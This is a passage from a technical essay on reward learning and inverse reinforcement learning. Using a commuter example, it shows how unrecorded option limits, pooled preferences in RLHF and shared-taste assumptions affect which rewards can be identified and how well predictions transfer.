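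Real trips are harder to interpret because nobody knows the true weights. In *Mode choice with latent availability and consideration*, Calastri, Hess and colleagues (2019) used 5,149 trips that 102 people in and around Pisa had recorded on their phones. Only 54 had reported which means of transport they had. When the researchers assumed that everyone could use every means of transport, they estimated that people would pay about €21 to save an hour in a car. When they inferred availability from sex, age and education, the estimate fell to about €15 and the model fitted the trips much better. The size of the fall is uncertain because the estimates have standard errors of €8.5 and €5.2. Each estimate is the weight on time divided by the weight on cost, so ignoring people's limits can raise it even if both weights shrink.

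### When choices do not follow the softmax

Even if the learner gives each option a separate value, pooling is sure to preserve the comparison between bus and bicycle only if choices follow the softmax and today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's. Suppose half of all mornings are wet and the learner has no weather records. On wet mornings everyone likes the car best, then the bus, then the bicycle, but on dry mornings everyone likes the bicycle best. Everyone therefore cycles on dry mornings, while on wet mornings car owners drive and the others take the bus.

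If half the commuters own cars, 50 per cent of the pooled trips are by bicycle, 25 by bus and 25 by car. The learner infers that the bicycle has a reward 0.69 higher than the bus, yet commuters without cars use both equally often. Under the softmax, commuters who lost their cars would increase their bus and bicycle trips by the same proportion, but here they replace every car trip with a bus trip.

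### Which wrong assumptions do the most damage

Freedman and colleagues, who gave the example of the overlooked peanuts, sorted the possible mismatches between feasible and assumed sets into five classes, each labeled with a letter and a number. The letter is A if the person's best option across both sets is feasible for her, and B if only the learner's assumed set contains it. The number describes how the two sets relate.

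The researchers tested the classes in four 20-by-20 gridworlds. A simulated robot started in one corner and had up to 35 moves to reach a goal in the opposite corner. Squares contained varying amounts of lava, and the reward depended on lava, reaching the goal and how long the journey took. The robot was given the weight on reaching the goal and had to infer the other two weights from one demonstration. A simulated person supplied the best route in her feasible set, and the robot interpreted it using the softmax rule over its assumed set. They drew six random pairs of sets for each class in each gridworld.

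They compared each result with what the robot would have inferred from the true feasible set. *Regret* is how much true reward the robot lost by acting on the mistaken belief, so a negative value means the mistake helped. They also used *entropy*, which measures how spread out a belief is, to check whether the mistake made the robot too sure or too unsure.

| Class | Assumed set compared with feasible set | Best option feasible? | Usual effect on confidence | Mean regret |
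|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | smaller | yes | too sure | 0.04 |
| A2 | larger | yes | too unsure | −0.04 |
| A3 | overlapping | yes | too sure | −0.001 |
| B2 | larger | no | too unsure | 0.228 |
| B3 | overlapping | no | no clear pattern | 2.059 |

Median regret was zero in every class, so most mistakes left the robot's behaviour no worse. The high mean for B3 comes from a few very bad cases, the worst with a regret of 24.7.

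Those cases arose because the person's choice can be the worst option in the assumed set. For example, a commuter can take the bus or cycle, but the learner assumes she can take the bus or drive. She takes the bus because she prefers it to cycling, and the learner wrongly infers that she prefers it to driving, when she would rather drive. If the learner had assumed all three options (class B2), it would at least have correctly inferred that she prefers the bus to cycling. A commuter who can only take the bus is also in B2, but she has no worse option to reject, so her choice gives the learner no such evidence. Half of the people in the bus-or-car derivation have only one option like this.

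Freedman and colleagues also tested a more realistic mistake in a fifth gridworld. A person might take "goal" to mean the end of the journey and consider only routes that finish there. The robot wrongly assumed that she had also considered a route that avoided the lava but never reached the goal. Her best route was long and crossed some lava, so the robot inferred that she minded distance and lava less than she did. Including that one extra route produced a regret of 0.666.

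They also prove that mismatches can be harmless on average. Suppose a person would choose the same thing from either of two sets, $X$ and $Y$. If she has $X$ but the robot assumes $Y$, the robot forms the belief it should form when she has $Y$, and the reverse happens if she has $Y$ but the robot assumes $X$. The regret in one case offsets the regret in the other, so expected regret is zero if both cases are equally likely. This explains why the figures for A1 and A2 are mirror images.

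The theorem doesn't cover binding limits, because a person under a binding limit by definition chooses differently than she would without it. A commuter who would drive if she had a car takes the bus when she has none, so swapping the sets of options changes the evidence as well as its interpretation. The two kinds of mistake also aren't equally likely in practice, since learners commonly assume that everyone had every option.

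Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set of options, because this makes the disastrous B3 cases rarer. McFadden's result supports a small set. When a robot sees only one demonstration, it may be reasonable to assume the large set to avoid the worst case. With many records and binding limits, the small set is safer, because each option wrongly added for some people biases the estimate, and more records don't reduce that bias.

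### People who disagree and people who lack an option

Researchers have studied a closely related problem in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), where people compare pairs of answers from a chatbot, a learner fits one reward to the comparisons, and a second stage trains the chatbot to score highly on that reward. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's comparisons but is missing from the learner's data. Its main example is who the person is, but whether she owns a car would also count.

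They prove that pooling comparisons over hidden context ranks options by their *Borda count*, a voting score equal to the average probability that an option is preferred to the others. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof for the case where each option has its own score. At the best fit, the model's predicted average win rate for each option must equal the option's recorded win rate. Options with higher rewards have higher predicted win rates, so ranking by reward gives the same order as ranking by recorded win rate. The bus-or-car derivation works the same way, except that the model must match the shares of trips.

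An option can win a Borda count even if most people would not have chosen it. In an example from *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025), two people rank red above green above blue, and three rank blue above red above green. Red wins seven of the individual comparisons, blue six and green two. The learned reward therefore favours red, although three of the five people like blue best.

Pooling people's comparisons can also hide how strong their preferences are. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from rich families and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are for students from poor families. Suppose 80 per cent of users lose 1 unit of value from this information and 20 per cent gain 10. Including it gains users 1.2 units on average, but the pooled reward is higher for leaving it out because users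 choose that in most comparisons.

Pooled comparisons rank options by average value if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option, independently of the others. Lacking a car affects only the option of driving, so this condition fails for commuters. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, even unlimited comparisons can't guarantee the right ranking by average value. The commuters' pooled share of 44 per cent is similarly ambiguous. It fits a population in which half have no car and driving is worth 2, one in which a quarter have no car and driving is worth 0.35, and one in which everyone has a car and driving is worth $-0.24$.

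People who compare two chatbot answers can choose either, so their disagreements are real and someone has to decide how to settle them. The commuters all agree, but a learner that wrongly assumes everyone has a car in effect counts each bus trip by a person without one as a vote against driving. *Heterogeneous Choice Sets and Preferences* points out that the basic argument for reading preferences from choices fails when the options are unknown.

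Several replies to the Borda result concern the choice of voting rule. *Differential Voting* (2026) proposes alternative fitting objectives so that designers can choose the rule openly. The way people collect the labels matters too. Halpern and colleagues note that if designers first reduce each pair's labels to the majority verdict, the fit ranks options by how many pairwise majorities they win. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Xiao and colleagues proved in 2025 that the fit respects majority preferences if a single evaluator labels each pair.

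None of this would help the commuters. A majority vote over the pooled mornings also picks the bus, by 56 to 44. A different rule can handle real disagreement more fairly, but here the votes themselves are wrong.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that the learner estimate a spread of values for each option instead of a single number. They tested this on chatbot comparisons, half labelled for helpfulness and half for harmlessness. In one version of the method, the visible features explained 89 per cent of the variation in values for the helpfulness half and 77 per cent for the harmlessness half, but only 53 per cent when the halves were combined, which showed that the features left out something relevant. For commuters, the method could reveal that people's choices about the car differ, but the spread would look the same whether half of them disliked driving or had no car.

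### Whose values the pooled reward represents

*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) describes the pooled reward as belonging to a "mythical" user whose tastes best explain everyone's comparisons taken together. In the bus-or-car example, this user values driving at $-0.24$ and drives on 44 per cent of mornings, neither of which is true of any real commuter.

They ask how much real people can lose when a system serves this user. Their measure, *distortion*, is the best achievable average value divided by the average value that a method delivers, in the worst case. They put each person's values between 0 and 1 and let $\beta$ measure how sharply choices respond to differences in value. If each person makes one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least

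$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

At $\beta=5$ this bound is about 2.5, so for some populations any method delivers at most 40 per cent of the value people could have had, even with infinitely many comparisons. For large $\beta$, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice the bound. A method that works from the pairwise contests without fitting a single reward comes close to the bound. These results concern people who disagree about options they all have, so they don't measure the loss from missing options.

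The mythical user also depends on who supplies the most data. Lin and Brown (2026) prove in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* that once one group's share of the comparisons passes a threshold, the pooled reward ranks all the options the same way that group does. With ten options, a share above 90 per cent is always enough. In their simulations, one group supplied ten times as much data as the others, and the learned reward scored that group's favourite behaviour too highly.

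More encouragingly, they also found that if everyone strongly prefers safe behaviour to unsafe behaviour, safe behaviour scores higher under the pooled reward, even when people disagree about everything else. This also happened in the simulations. Similarly, the comparison between bus and bicycle, which everyone could make and agreed on, survived averaging. However, Halpern and colleagues' theorem shows that a learner restricted to shared features can reverse a unanimous preference.

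A learner that ignores access treats people without cars as if they ranked the car last, so recording more of their trips lowers the estimated value of driving for everyone. If most of the records come from car owners, the estimate moves towards the correct value of 2, but only because the data mostly leave out people without cars.

### When more data makes the error more confident

With one morning from each of 100 commuters, the pooled estimate of $-0.24$ has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about $-0.63$ to 0.16. This interval includes zero, so it doesn't show which option people prefer. With one morning from each of 10,000 commuters, the interval runs from $-0.28$ to $-0.20$, so the learner infers with high confidence that people prefer the bus. Both intervals exclude the true value of 2.

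In simulations by Crawford and colleagues, when half the people lacked an option, the error in the estimated weight was about 100 times the standard deviation between runs. A researcher who repeated the study would have got almost the same wrong answer each time, and might have mistaken the agreement for confirmation.

More mornings of data from the same people can help if the learner records who made each trip. If everyone really drove on 44 per cent of mornings, the chance that a given commuter would never drive in 20 mornings would be about 1 in 110,000, yet in the example about half of them never do. A learner that uses individual records can therefore detect that one reward and one assumed set of options don't describe these people, but it can't determine whether their tastes or their options differ.

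## When known differences between people reveal the shared reward

Known differences between people's circumstances can help the learner infer their reward. Suppose everyone has the same reward, and the learner is given each person's feasible set, transition probabilities and discount factor. One commuter's behaviour still leaves one number per state undetermined, but the behaviour of a second commuter in different circumstances can supply the missing information.

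### Two commuters with the same tastes

A commuter keeps any car she buys. Each morning before she has a car, she can take the bus or buy one, and once she has a car, she can take the bus or drive. Her discount factor is 0.9. Because of potential shaping, she would behave the same if buying a car were worth $0.9k$ more to her and each later day with the car were worth $0.1k$ less, for any number $k$.

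A second commuter has the same tastes, but his cars always break down for good after one day, whether or not he drives them. He would behave the same if buying a car were worth $0.9m$ more and having it for the day were worth $m$ less, for any $m$. His daily loss is larger than the first commuter's because the gain from buying must be canceled in a single day.

Since the two commuters share a reward, the same changes to it must fit both commuters' behaviour. The gains from buying match only if $k=m$, and the daily losses match only if $0.1k=m$, so $k$ and $m$ must both be zero. The learner can therefore work out the reward up to a constant, which it could not do from either commuter's behaviour alone.

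Cao and colleagues proved the general version. They call a pair of environments *value-distinguishing* if the only potential shapings the two share are constant shifts. For such a pair, at most one reward fits both people's behaviour, up to a constant. Rolland and colleagues found this definition hard to check, so they derived an equivalent condition that a computer can test.

### The rank condition

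For person $i$, let $P_a^i$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under action $a$, with a row for each state today and a column for each state tomorrow. Let $v^i$ list what each state is worth to that person. The formula that gives a reward from a policy and the worth of the states applies to both people:

$$r(\cdot,a)=\lambda\log\pi_1(a\mid\cdot)+(I-\gamma_1P_a^1)\,v^1=\lambda\log\pi_2(a\mid\cdot)+(I-\gamma_2P_a^2)\,v^2$$

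Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and the dot means that the equation holds for every state. Subtracting one expression from the other eliminates the reward:

$$(I-\gamma_1P_a^1)\,v^1-(I-\gamma_2P_a^2)\,v^2=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_2(a\mid\cdot)}{\pi_1(a\mid\cdot)}$$

The learner knows everything in this equation except $v^1$ and $v^2$. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, stacking the equations for all the actions gives $nk$ equations in $2n$ unknowns. The unknowns are multiplied by the matrix

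$$M_{12}=\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P_{a_1}^1 & -(I-\gamma_2P_{a_1}^2)\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P_{a_k}^1 & -(I-\gamma_2P_{a_k}^2)\end{pmatrix}$$

The rank of this matrix is the number of independent equations. It can never reach $2n$, because adding a constant $c$ to every reward raises $v^1$ by $c/(1-\gamma_1)$ and $v^2$ by $c/(1-\gamma_2)$ and leaves every equation true. Rolland and colleagues prove that the learner can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if

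$$\operatorname{rank}M_{12}=2n-1$$

The two commuters' two states and two actions give four equations, three of which are independent, as the condition requires. If both commuters kept their cars for good, the rank of the matrix would be 2, and observing both would reveal no more about the reward than observing one. The matrix doesn't include behaviour, so a researcher who knows two people's circumstances can check whether observing them would be informative before recording anything they do.

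The learner usually has more equations than it needs and can use the spare ones to test the assumption that tastes are shared. In the commuter example, the spare equation requires the two people to drive equally often on mornings when they have a car, and if they do not, no single reward fits both.

Passing this test is only weak evidence. Suppose buying a car is worth 1 more to the second commuter than to the first, and their tastes are otherwise the same. They still drive equally often when they have cars, so the learner finds a reward that fits both perfectly. But that reward assigns buying a car a value 1.11 higher than the first commuter does, which is more than it is worth to either of them.

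### Patience, deadlines and further people

The two people can also live in the same environment and differ only in how much they care about the future. The condition then becomes

$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix}P_{a_1}-P_{a_2}\\ \vdots\\ P_{a_1}-P_{a_k}\end{pmatrix}=n-1$$

Comparing two people with different discount factors reveals their shared reward only if the learner knows both factors and the people's actions have enough influence on which states they reach. Their influence is too weak if the learner can give the states scores, not all equal, so that the expected score of tomorrow's state is the same whatever anyone does today. When their influence is strong enough, an impatient person's choices mostly show what she likes now, and a patient person's choices also show what she is working towards.

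Cao and colleagues demonstrated this with a randomly generated problem with 10 states and 5 actions. They first gave the learner the exact policy of one agent with a discount factor of 0.95 and ran the fit from six random starting points. The learner reproduced the policy almost perfectly but got the reward wrong. When they added the policy of a second agent with a discount factor of 0.25, the learner recovered the reward up to a constant from every starting point, apart from small numerical errors.

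A learner can sometimes use one person with a deadline instead of two people. Suppose a commuter's job ends on a known date, her reward does not change over time, and the learner knows what each state is worth to her at the end. On the last morning, the learner already knows the value of every state she could end in, so her choice shows what she gets from each action that day. Her earlier choices then show how she values the days that follow. Cao and colleagues prove that this is enough if she can reach every state by the deadline and her possible courses of action divide her time among the states in sufficiently varied ways. Rolland and colleagues suggest that a learner could also use a single person by observing her while the environment changes and her reward stays the same.

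If two people are not enough, the learner can add a third. The third person brings $n$ new unknowns and $nk$ new equations:

$$M_{123}=\begin{pmatrix}I-\gamma_1P_a^1 & -(I-\gamma_2P_a^2) & 0\\ I-\gamma_1P_a^1 & 0 & -(I-\gamma_3P_a^3)\end{pmatrix}_{\text{stacked over all }a}$$

The reward is then recoverable up to a constant if and only if the rank is $3n-1$. The same construction works for any number of people.

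In simulations, two demonstrators were often enough. Rolland and colleagues generated random environments with 18 states and 5 actions, where the condition requires a rank of 35, and found that rank in all 100 trials. They also used a gridworld of 100 squares in which moves were sometimes random. The condition held when one agent's moves were random 20 per cent of the time and the other's 40 per cent, and when two agents differed only in their discount factors. In both cases, the learner recovered the reward up to a constant.

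These tests gave the learner exact policies. They also used random environments, which are a favourable case because they almost never resemble each other. The environments of two commuters in the same city are much more alike.

### Variables that nobody controls

Some differences between people don't help reveal the shared reward, however many people the learner observes. Rolland and colleagues call part of the state *exogenous* if it depends only on its own previous value, and not on people's actions or the rest of the state. For a commuter, fuel prices and the weather are exogenous, and so is her income if her choices don't affect it.

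As the first section showed with wealth, such a variable always leaves part of the reward undetermined. The learner can add a bonus $c(e)$ to every reward received while the variable has the value $e$. Nobody can influence $e$, so each person expects the same total bonus whatever they do and makes the same choices as before. This is true even if the variable behaves differently in each person's environment, so a new demonstrator cannot rule the bonus out. If the variable has 20 possible values, at least 20 numbers remain undetermined.

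This is harmless for predicting commutes as long as people can't control the variable. It becomes a problem if someone offers the commuters a training course that raises their incomes, because the learner has no basis for predicting how much they would give up to move from one income to another.

Rolland and colleagues studied the problem in an economic model of a firm that decides how much to invest. The firm controls its capital, but its productivity changes on its own. With 20 levels of each, there are 400 states, so the learner needs a rank of 799. Two firms that differed only in how much their productivity varied gave a rank of 552, which leaves 248 numbers undetermined. Only one of these is the harmless constant. Bonuses for the 20 productivity levels account for 20 of the 248. The others probably remain because investment changes capital in the same way in both firms.

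The researchers solved this problem by specifying the reward as a weighted sum of three features: the firm's output, the capital left after depreciation and the amount invested. This added three unknown weights to the 800 unknown values, and the enlarged matrix had rank 803, so the learner could solve for all of them. It recovered the reward exactly, without a constant shift, because no combination of the three features is the same in every state. A bonus that depends only on productivity isn't a combination of these features either, so the learner can rule it out.

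### Predicting behaviour in one more environment

A learner that wants only to predict what people would do in a particular new environment may not need the whole reward. Rolland and colleagues prove that every reward that fits the first two people gives the right behaviour in a third environment if and only if

$$\operatorname{rank}M_{12}=\operatorname{rank}M_{123}-n$$

A third person adds $n$ unknowns to the data, one for how much each state is worth to her. If her equations raise the rank by exactly $n$, they determine only those unknowns and add no information about the shared reward. In that case the learner could already have predicted her behaviour. If they raise the rank by more than $n$, at least one of the rewards that fit the first two people gives the wrong behaviour in her environment.

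Exogenous variables, such as the weather, illustrate the difference. A learner that cannot infer whether commuters are happier in dry weather may still predict what they would do in a rainier town, since commuters cannot control the rain there either.

The two firms satisfied this weaker condition. Their productivity shocks had standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04. The learned reward gave the right investment policy for a firm whose shocks had a standard deviation of 0.6, even though 248 numbers were undetermined and most of them did more than shift the reward by a constant.

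In another test, a random wind pushed each demonstrator one extra square per period, and the probability of each wind direction differed between demonstrators. The learner never recovered the full reward, but each new demonstrator up to the fourth narrowed it down. With four, the learner could predict behaviour under any distribution of winds, and more demonstrators added nothing. Rolland and colleagues suspect that the number of demonstrators needed is related to the number of wind directions.

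Rewards learned from people who differ in patience transfer less reliably. Rolland and colleagues show that observing two people with different discount factors in one environment is enough to predict a third person with any other discount factor if one action's transition matrix commutes with all the others. This means that taking that action before or after any other leads to the same distribution of states. They give an example with three states and two actions where the matrices don't commute and the prediction can fail. The condition isn't necessary, since the transfer also worked in the windy gridworld, where edges prevent the moves from commuting exactly.

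### Environments that are almost the same

Two environments can pass the rank condition and still be too similar to be useful. Suppose the second commuter gets 0.1 more reward than the first from each day with a car, whether or not he drives. If his cars always fail after a day, the learner overestimates the first commuter's reward for buying a car by 0.1. If his cars have only a 1 per cent chance of failing each day, the rank is still 3, but the learner overestimates that reward by 10.

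A small difference in taste causes such a large error because the learner attributes the whole difference in the two people's behaviour to the difference in their cars' reliability. When reliability hardly differs, only a very large reward can explain even a small difference in behaviour. Errors from limited data can grow in the same way. Cao and colleagues therefore recommend checking how sensitive the solution of the equations is to small errors, as well as whether it is unique.

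*Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* uses the angles between two environments' reward sets to measure how much the environments differ. The first angle is always zero because both sets contain the constant shifts. The larger the second angle, the better a reward learned from the two people carries over to a new environment. For the commuters, this favours recruiting people whose cars differ greatly in reliability over many people with similar cars.

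Estimated transition probabilities cause another difficulty, since small random errors can raise a matrix's rank. Two people in identical environments may seem different enough just because the learner has estimated their transitions separately. Rolland and colleagues give a safer test. Let $\sigma$ be the second smallest singular value of the estimated matrix, which measures how close the matrix is to failing the condition, and let $\epsilon$ be the largest error in any of the estimated transition matrices. The true environments satisfy the condition if

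$$\sigma>\epsilon\,\sqrt{2k}\,\max(\gamma_1,\gamma_2)$$

where $k$ is again the number of actions. Villin and colleagues go further and let the learner choose which environments to see demonstrations in, so that it needs as few as possible. They give the first algorithms of this kind with guarantees on how many demonstrations are enough to learn a transferable reward. Researchers can rarely assign people to environments, but they can choose whom to recruit.

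### When people lack some of the options

All these theorems assume that every person takes every action with positive probability, which is unrealistic when people have different feasible sets. If someone has no car, the probability that she drives is zero and its logarithm is minus infinity. The learner then can't use the equation that compares her driving with other people's, and has only the remaining equations.

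A single state shows what the learner loses. Suppose today's choice has no effect on tomorrow. For each option $a$ in person $i$'s feasible set, the softmax rule gives

$$r(a)=\lambda\log\pi_i(a)+C_i$$

where $C_i$ is the same for all her options and the learner does not know it. Comparing two of her options cancels $C_i$.

Suppose person 1 chooses from $\{a,b\}$ and person 2 from $\{b,c\}$. Then

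$$r(a)-r(b)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_1(a)}{\pi_1(b)},\qquad r(b)-r(c)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_2(b)}{\pi_2(c)}$$

Adding $r(a)-r(b)$ and $r(b)-r(c)$ gives $r(a)-r(c)$, although nobody had both $a$ and $c$. For example, suppose $\lambda$ is 1, people with a car and a bus drive on 73 per cent of mornings, and people with a bus and a bicycle take the bus on 73 per cent. Then the car is worth 1 more than the bus and the bus is worth 1 more than the bicycle, so the car is worth 2 more than the bicycle. The learner can predict that someone with only a car and a bicycle would drive on $e^2/(1+e^2)$, or 88 per cent, of mornings.

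Now suppose person 1 chooses from $\{a,b\}$ and person 2 from $\{c,d\}$. The learner can find $r(a)-r(b)$ and $r(c)-r(d)$, but it can add any number $t$ to both $r(c)$ and $r(d)$, raise $C_2$ by $t$, and fit the data just as well. It therefore can't tell whether $a$ is better than $c$, however much data it has. If people in the countryside choose between a car and a taxi while people in the city choose between a bus and a bicycle, their choices don't reveal whether a car is better than a bus.

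The general rule can be shown in a diagram with a dot for each option and a line between two dots if at least one person could choose between them. The learner can compare any two options joined by a chain of lines. If the dots form three separate clusters, it leaves two differences between clusters undetermined, in addition to the usual constant. In most places nearly everyone with a car could also take a bus, which makes the bus a useful link.

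The chain depends on the softmax rule. The commuters in the earlier example all like the car best on wet mornings and the bicycle best on dry ones. If half of mornings are wet, people with a car and a bicycle use each half the time, and so do people with a bus and a bicycle. A learner without weather records infers that the car and the bus are equally good, and that people with only those two would use them equally. But these people would drive on every wet morning, so the prediction is right only if they take the bus on every dry one.

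With several states, earlier choices can sometimes let the learner compare options that nobody chose between. Suppose people in both the countryside and the city decide each evening whether to work at home or at the office the next day. If the people with a car and a taxi choose the office more often than those with a bus and a bicycle, the learner can infer how much better the first pair of options is, and so compare the car with the bus. This works only if a day at home is worth the same to both groups and leads to the same future, and if people know what transport they will have.

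If nobody had a certain option, such as a tram, its reward appears in none of the equations and could be any number. The learner can estimate the tram's reward only by assuming that people care about features the tram shares with existing options, such as travel time and cost. The same assumption can also join separate clusters. If only time and cost matter, the choice between $a$ and $b$ gives one equation for the two weights and the choice between $c$ and $d$ gives another. Together, these equations determine both weights unless the two choices involve the same trade-off.

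*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) proves a result of this kind for rewards built from known features. What the learner can recover depends on how the features differ between the feasible courses of action in each environment. The paper gives a pair of environments in which a reward learned in the first works in both, but one learned in the second can fail in the first. Similarly, a commuter whose options differ in both time and cost can show how she would choose if they all cost the same. If her options do all cost the same, her choices give no evidence about how she would respond to prices.

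### Choosing one reward when many fit

When several rewards fit the behavior of the available people, the learner may still have to choose one. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider a learner that has demonstrations from one environment and must act in another, subject to a budget. They divide earlier methods into three groups. Some pick any reward that fits, which may not be the right one. Others choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across the rewards that fit, which can be too cautious and hard to compute. The rest average over the rewards that fit.

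Averaging rewards requires choosing a weight for each one. A common choice is to weight all rewards between −1 and 1 equally. Lazzati and Metelli show that this favours some policies over others before the learner has seen any data, because more of those rewards lead to some policies than to others. They propose a different range of rewards that removes this imbalance in the original environment. The learner can then plan with the average of the rewards in that range, which they call the *centroid*.

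For people who follow the softmax rule, the centroid has a very simple form. Up to rescaling, it is the logarithm of the demonstrator's own policy:

$$\hat r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, use the same formula for a different purpose. They show that, with $\lambda=1$, it differs from the true reward only by potential shaping. If the transitions and the discount factor stay the same, shaping adds the same amount to the value of every policy, so the formula gives the correct difference in value between any two policies. It also gives the correct behaviour after someone removes options.

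In the first section, the commuter who can choose between a car, a bus and a bicycle drives on 67 per cent of mornings, takes the bus on 24 per cent and cycles on 9 per cent. The logarithms of these shares are about −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. If she loses the car, applying the softmax rule to the last two logarithms correctly predicts that she will take the bus on 73 per cent of mornings. When choices have later effects, the learner must also recalculate what each state is worth without the car. Van der Laan and colleagues provide confidence intervals for the resulting change in value, even when the learner estimates the policy and transitions with flexible machine-learning methods.

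A new budget cap in the same environment is equally easy to handle if no cap was binding when the learner recorded the behaviour, because shaping is harmless when only the caps change.

It is harder to predict what people would do when options are added than when they are removed. The method of van der Laan and colleagues requires the demonstrators to take every action with positive probability. The learner can therefore use car owners' records to predict what they would do without cars. To predict what people without cars would do if they had them, it needs records from other people who have cars, and it has to assume that both groups have the same tastes.

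The formula can also fail badly when the transitions change. If the reward is the logarithm of a policy, every state has a value of exactly zero under the softmax rule, whatever the transitions are, because the policy's action probabilities in each state add up to one. The learner therefore predicts that people will keep behaving exactly as before, so it does no better than copying them.

For example, suppose buying a car is worth −10 to a commuter, driving is worth 2 and taking the bus is worth 0. If cars last forever and $\gamma$ is 0.9, she buys one on 62 per cent of mornings when she has none. If cars start to fail after a day, she buys one on fewer than one such morning in 3,000, but the log-policy reward still predicts 62 per cent.

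The simulations by Lazzati and Metelli show a similar pattern. The demonstrator moved around a grid of 100 squares by choosing one of four arrows or staying put. In the new environment, each arrow moved the agent in the opposite direction. The resulting policies tended to repeat the demonstrator's actions, and closely resembled a policy designed to copy them. A person walking towards a shop would not keep pressing the same arrows once they began to take her away from it.

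Econometricians usually choose among the rewards by fixing the reward of one action in advance, for example by setting it to zero in every state. Deep knowledge of the setting justifies such a choice, and van der Laan and colleagues suggest that an outside option, such as doing nothing, is a reasonable candidate. In the commuter example, it is enough to assume that a bus trip is worth the same whether or not she has a car at home. This assumption removes the shaping that made buying a car and owning one interchangeable, so her behaviour alone gives the correct reward and the correct prediction of fewer than one purchase in 3,000 mornings.

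If the assumption is false, however, the learner gets a precise but wrong answer. A commuter may enjoy her bus trip more when she knows she has a car at home for the weekend. The learner cannot detect this from her weekday choices, because it can treat bus trips with and without a car at home as equally rewarding and still explain her behaviour by assigning a higher reward to the purchase itself. It could detect the mistake by also observing a second commuter whose cars last for a different length of time, as long as both commuters have the same tastes.

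## When the limits are unrecorded: separating them from tastes

The theorems in the last section assume that the learner knows each person's feasible set. Most records of behaviour contain only what people did, so the learner has to infer both tastes and limits from the same choices. In a single fixed environment, many combinations of tastes and limits fit those choices equally well.

### Two explanations for the same choices

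Suppose one commuter drives on 75 per cent of mornings and another on 50 per cent, and both otherwise take the bus. As before, driving costs £10 a day and the bus £4, $\lambda$ is 1, and today's choice has no effect on tomorrow.

Perhaps both value driving at 2 more than the bus and would drive on 88 per cent of mornings if they could afford to, but the first can spend an average of only £8.50 a day and the second only £7. Perhaps neither has a spending cap, and the first values driving at 1.10 more than the bus while the second likes the two equally. Or perhaps both value driving at 1.10 more, and only the second has a binding cap.

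Under all of these explanations, each commuter chooses independently every morning with the same fixed probability, so any given sequence of trips is equally likely under each explanation. No amount of this data can favour one over another. Econometricians call such explanations *observationally equivalent*. Their predictions differ only after a change. If the caps disappear, both commuters drive on 88 per cent of mornings under the first explanation, as often as before under the second, and on 75 per cent of mornings under the third. We could tell the explanations apart by raising people's budgets and watching what they do.

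This match is exact only if the limit is a cap on average spending. If the second commuter had a fixed weekly budget, she might run out of money by Friday, and the timing of her trips would then be evidence of a limit.

### What the assumption of shared tastes adds

The learner can make some progress by assuming that both commuters have the same tastes. The argument is a derivation from Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's Theorem 4.5, which describes all the rewards that fit one capped person. Let $v$ be the shared value of driving relative to the bus, $p_i$ the share of mornings on which person $i$ drives, and $\xi_i$ her shadow price per pound. Driving costs £6 more than the bus, so

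$$v=\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}+6\,\xi_i,\qquad \xi_i\ge 0$$

The first commuter's choices show that $v$ is at least 1.10, and the second's that it is at least 0. Since both statements are about the same $v$, it must be at least 1.10. With more people,

$$v\;\ge\;\max_i\,\ln\frac{p_i}{1-p_i}$$

The tightest bound comes from the person whose limit affects her least, and recording more mornings from anyone else doesn't improve it. The pooled estimate, which uses the average share of 62.5 per cent, is 0.51. If tastes are shared, this value is impossible, because a spending cap can only reduce driving, and nobody who valued driving at 0.51 would drive on 75 per cent of mornings.

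If the learner also knows that the first commuter has no binding limit, perhaps because her bank records show money left over every month, then $\xi_1$ is zero, $v$ is exactly 1.10 for both, and the second commuter's shadow price is 0.18 per pound. Without that knowledge, the learner can work out only that the second commuter's shadow price is 0.18 higher than the first's, not how high either one is.

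With more than two options, the learner can also test whether a spending cap explains the difference between two people. Suppose it fits a separate reward $\hat r_i$ to each person while ignoring the caps. In a single state, each fitted reward equals the shared reward minus $\xi_i c$, up to a constant, so

$$\hat r_1-\hat r_2=(\xi_2-\xi_1)\,c+\text{constant}$$

The difference between the two fitted rewards has to be proportional to the cost. (With several states, potential shaping can also add to the difference.) The commuter from the first section who has a car, a bus and a free bicycle uses them on 67, 24 and 9 per cent of mornings. Someone with the same tastes and a cap of £4.62 a day would use them on 31, 38 and 31 per cent. Relative to the bicycle, the first person's fitted rewards are 2 for the car and 1 for the bus, and the second's are 0 and 0.2. The differences, 2 and 0.8, are in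 the same ratio as the costs, £10 and £4.

If the second person had no cap and just liked driving less, the difference would be 2 for the car and 0 for the bus. The learner could then rule out that the two people share tastes and differ only in their budgets. It could not rule this out if the second person had plenty of money but hated spending it, because her dislike of each option would also be proportional to its price.

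The bound is fragile because it depends on the most extreme person in the data. If she drives a lot because she is unusually fond of driving, the learner attributes her fondness to everyone. Chance can also make someone look extreme. Suppose 100 commuters each drive with a probability of 75 per cent and the learner records 20 mornings for each. There is a 91 per cent chance that at least one of them drives on 19 or more of those mornings, and her record alone would put the bound at 2.94 or higher instead of 1.10. A learner that uses the maximum therefore needs long records, or has to allow for having picked the highest of many noisy estimates.

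### Repeated choices by the same person

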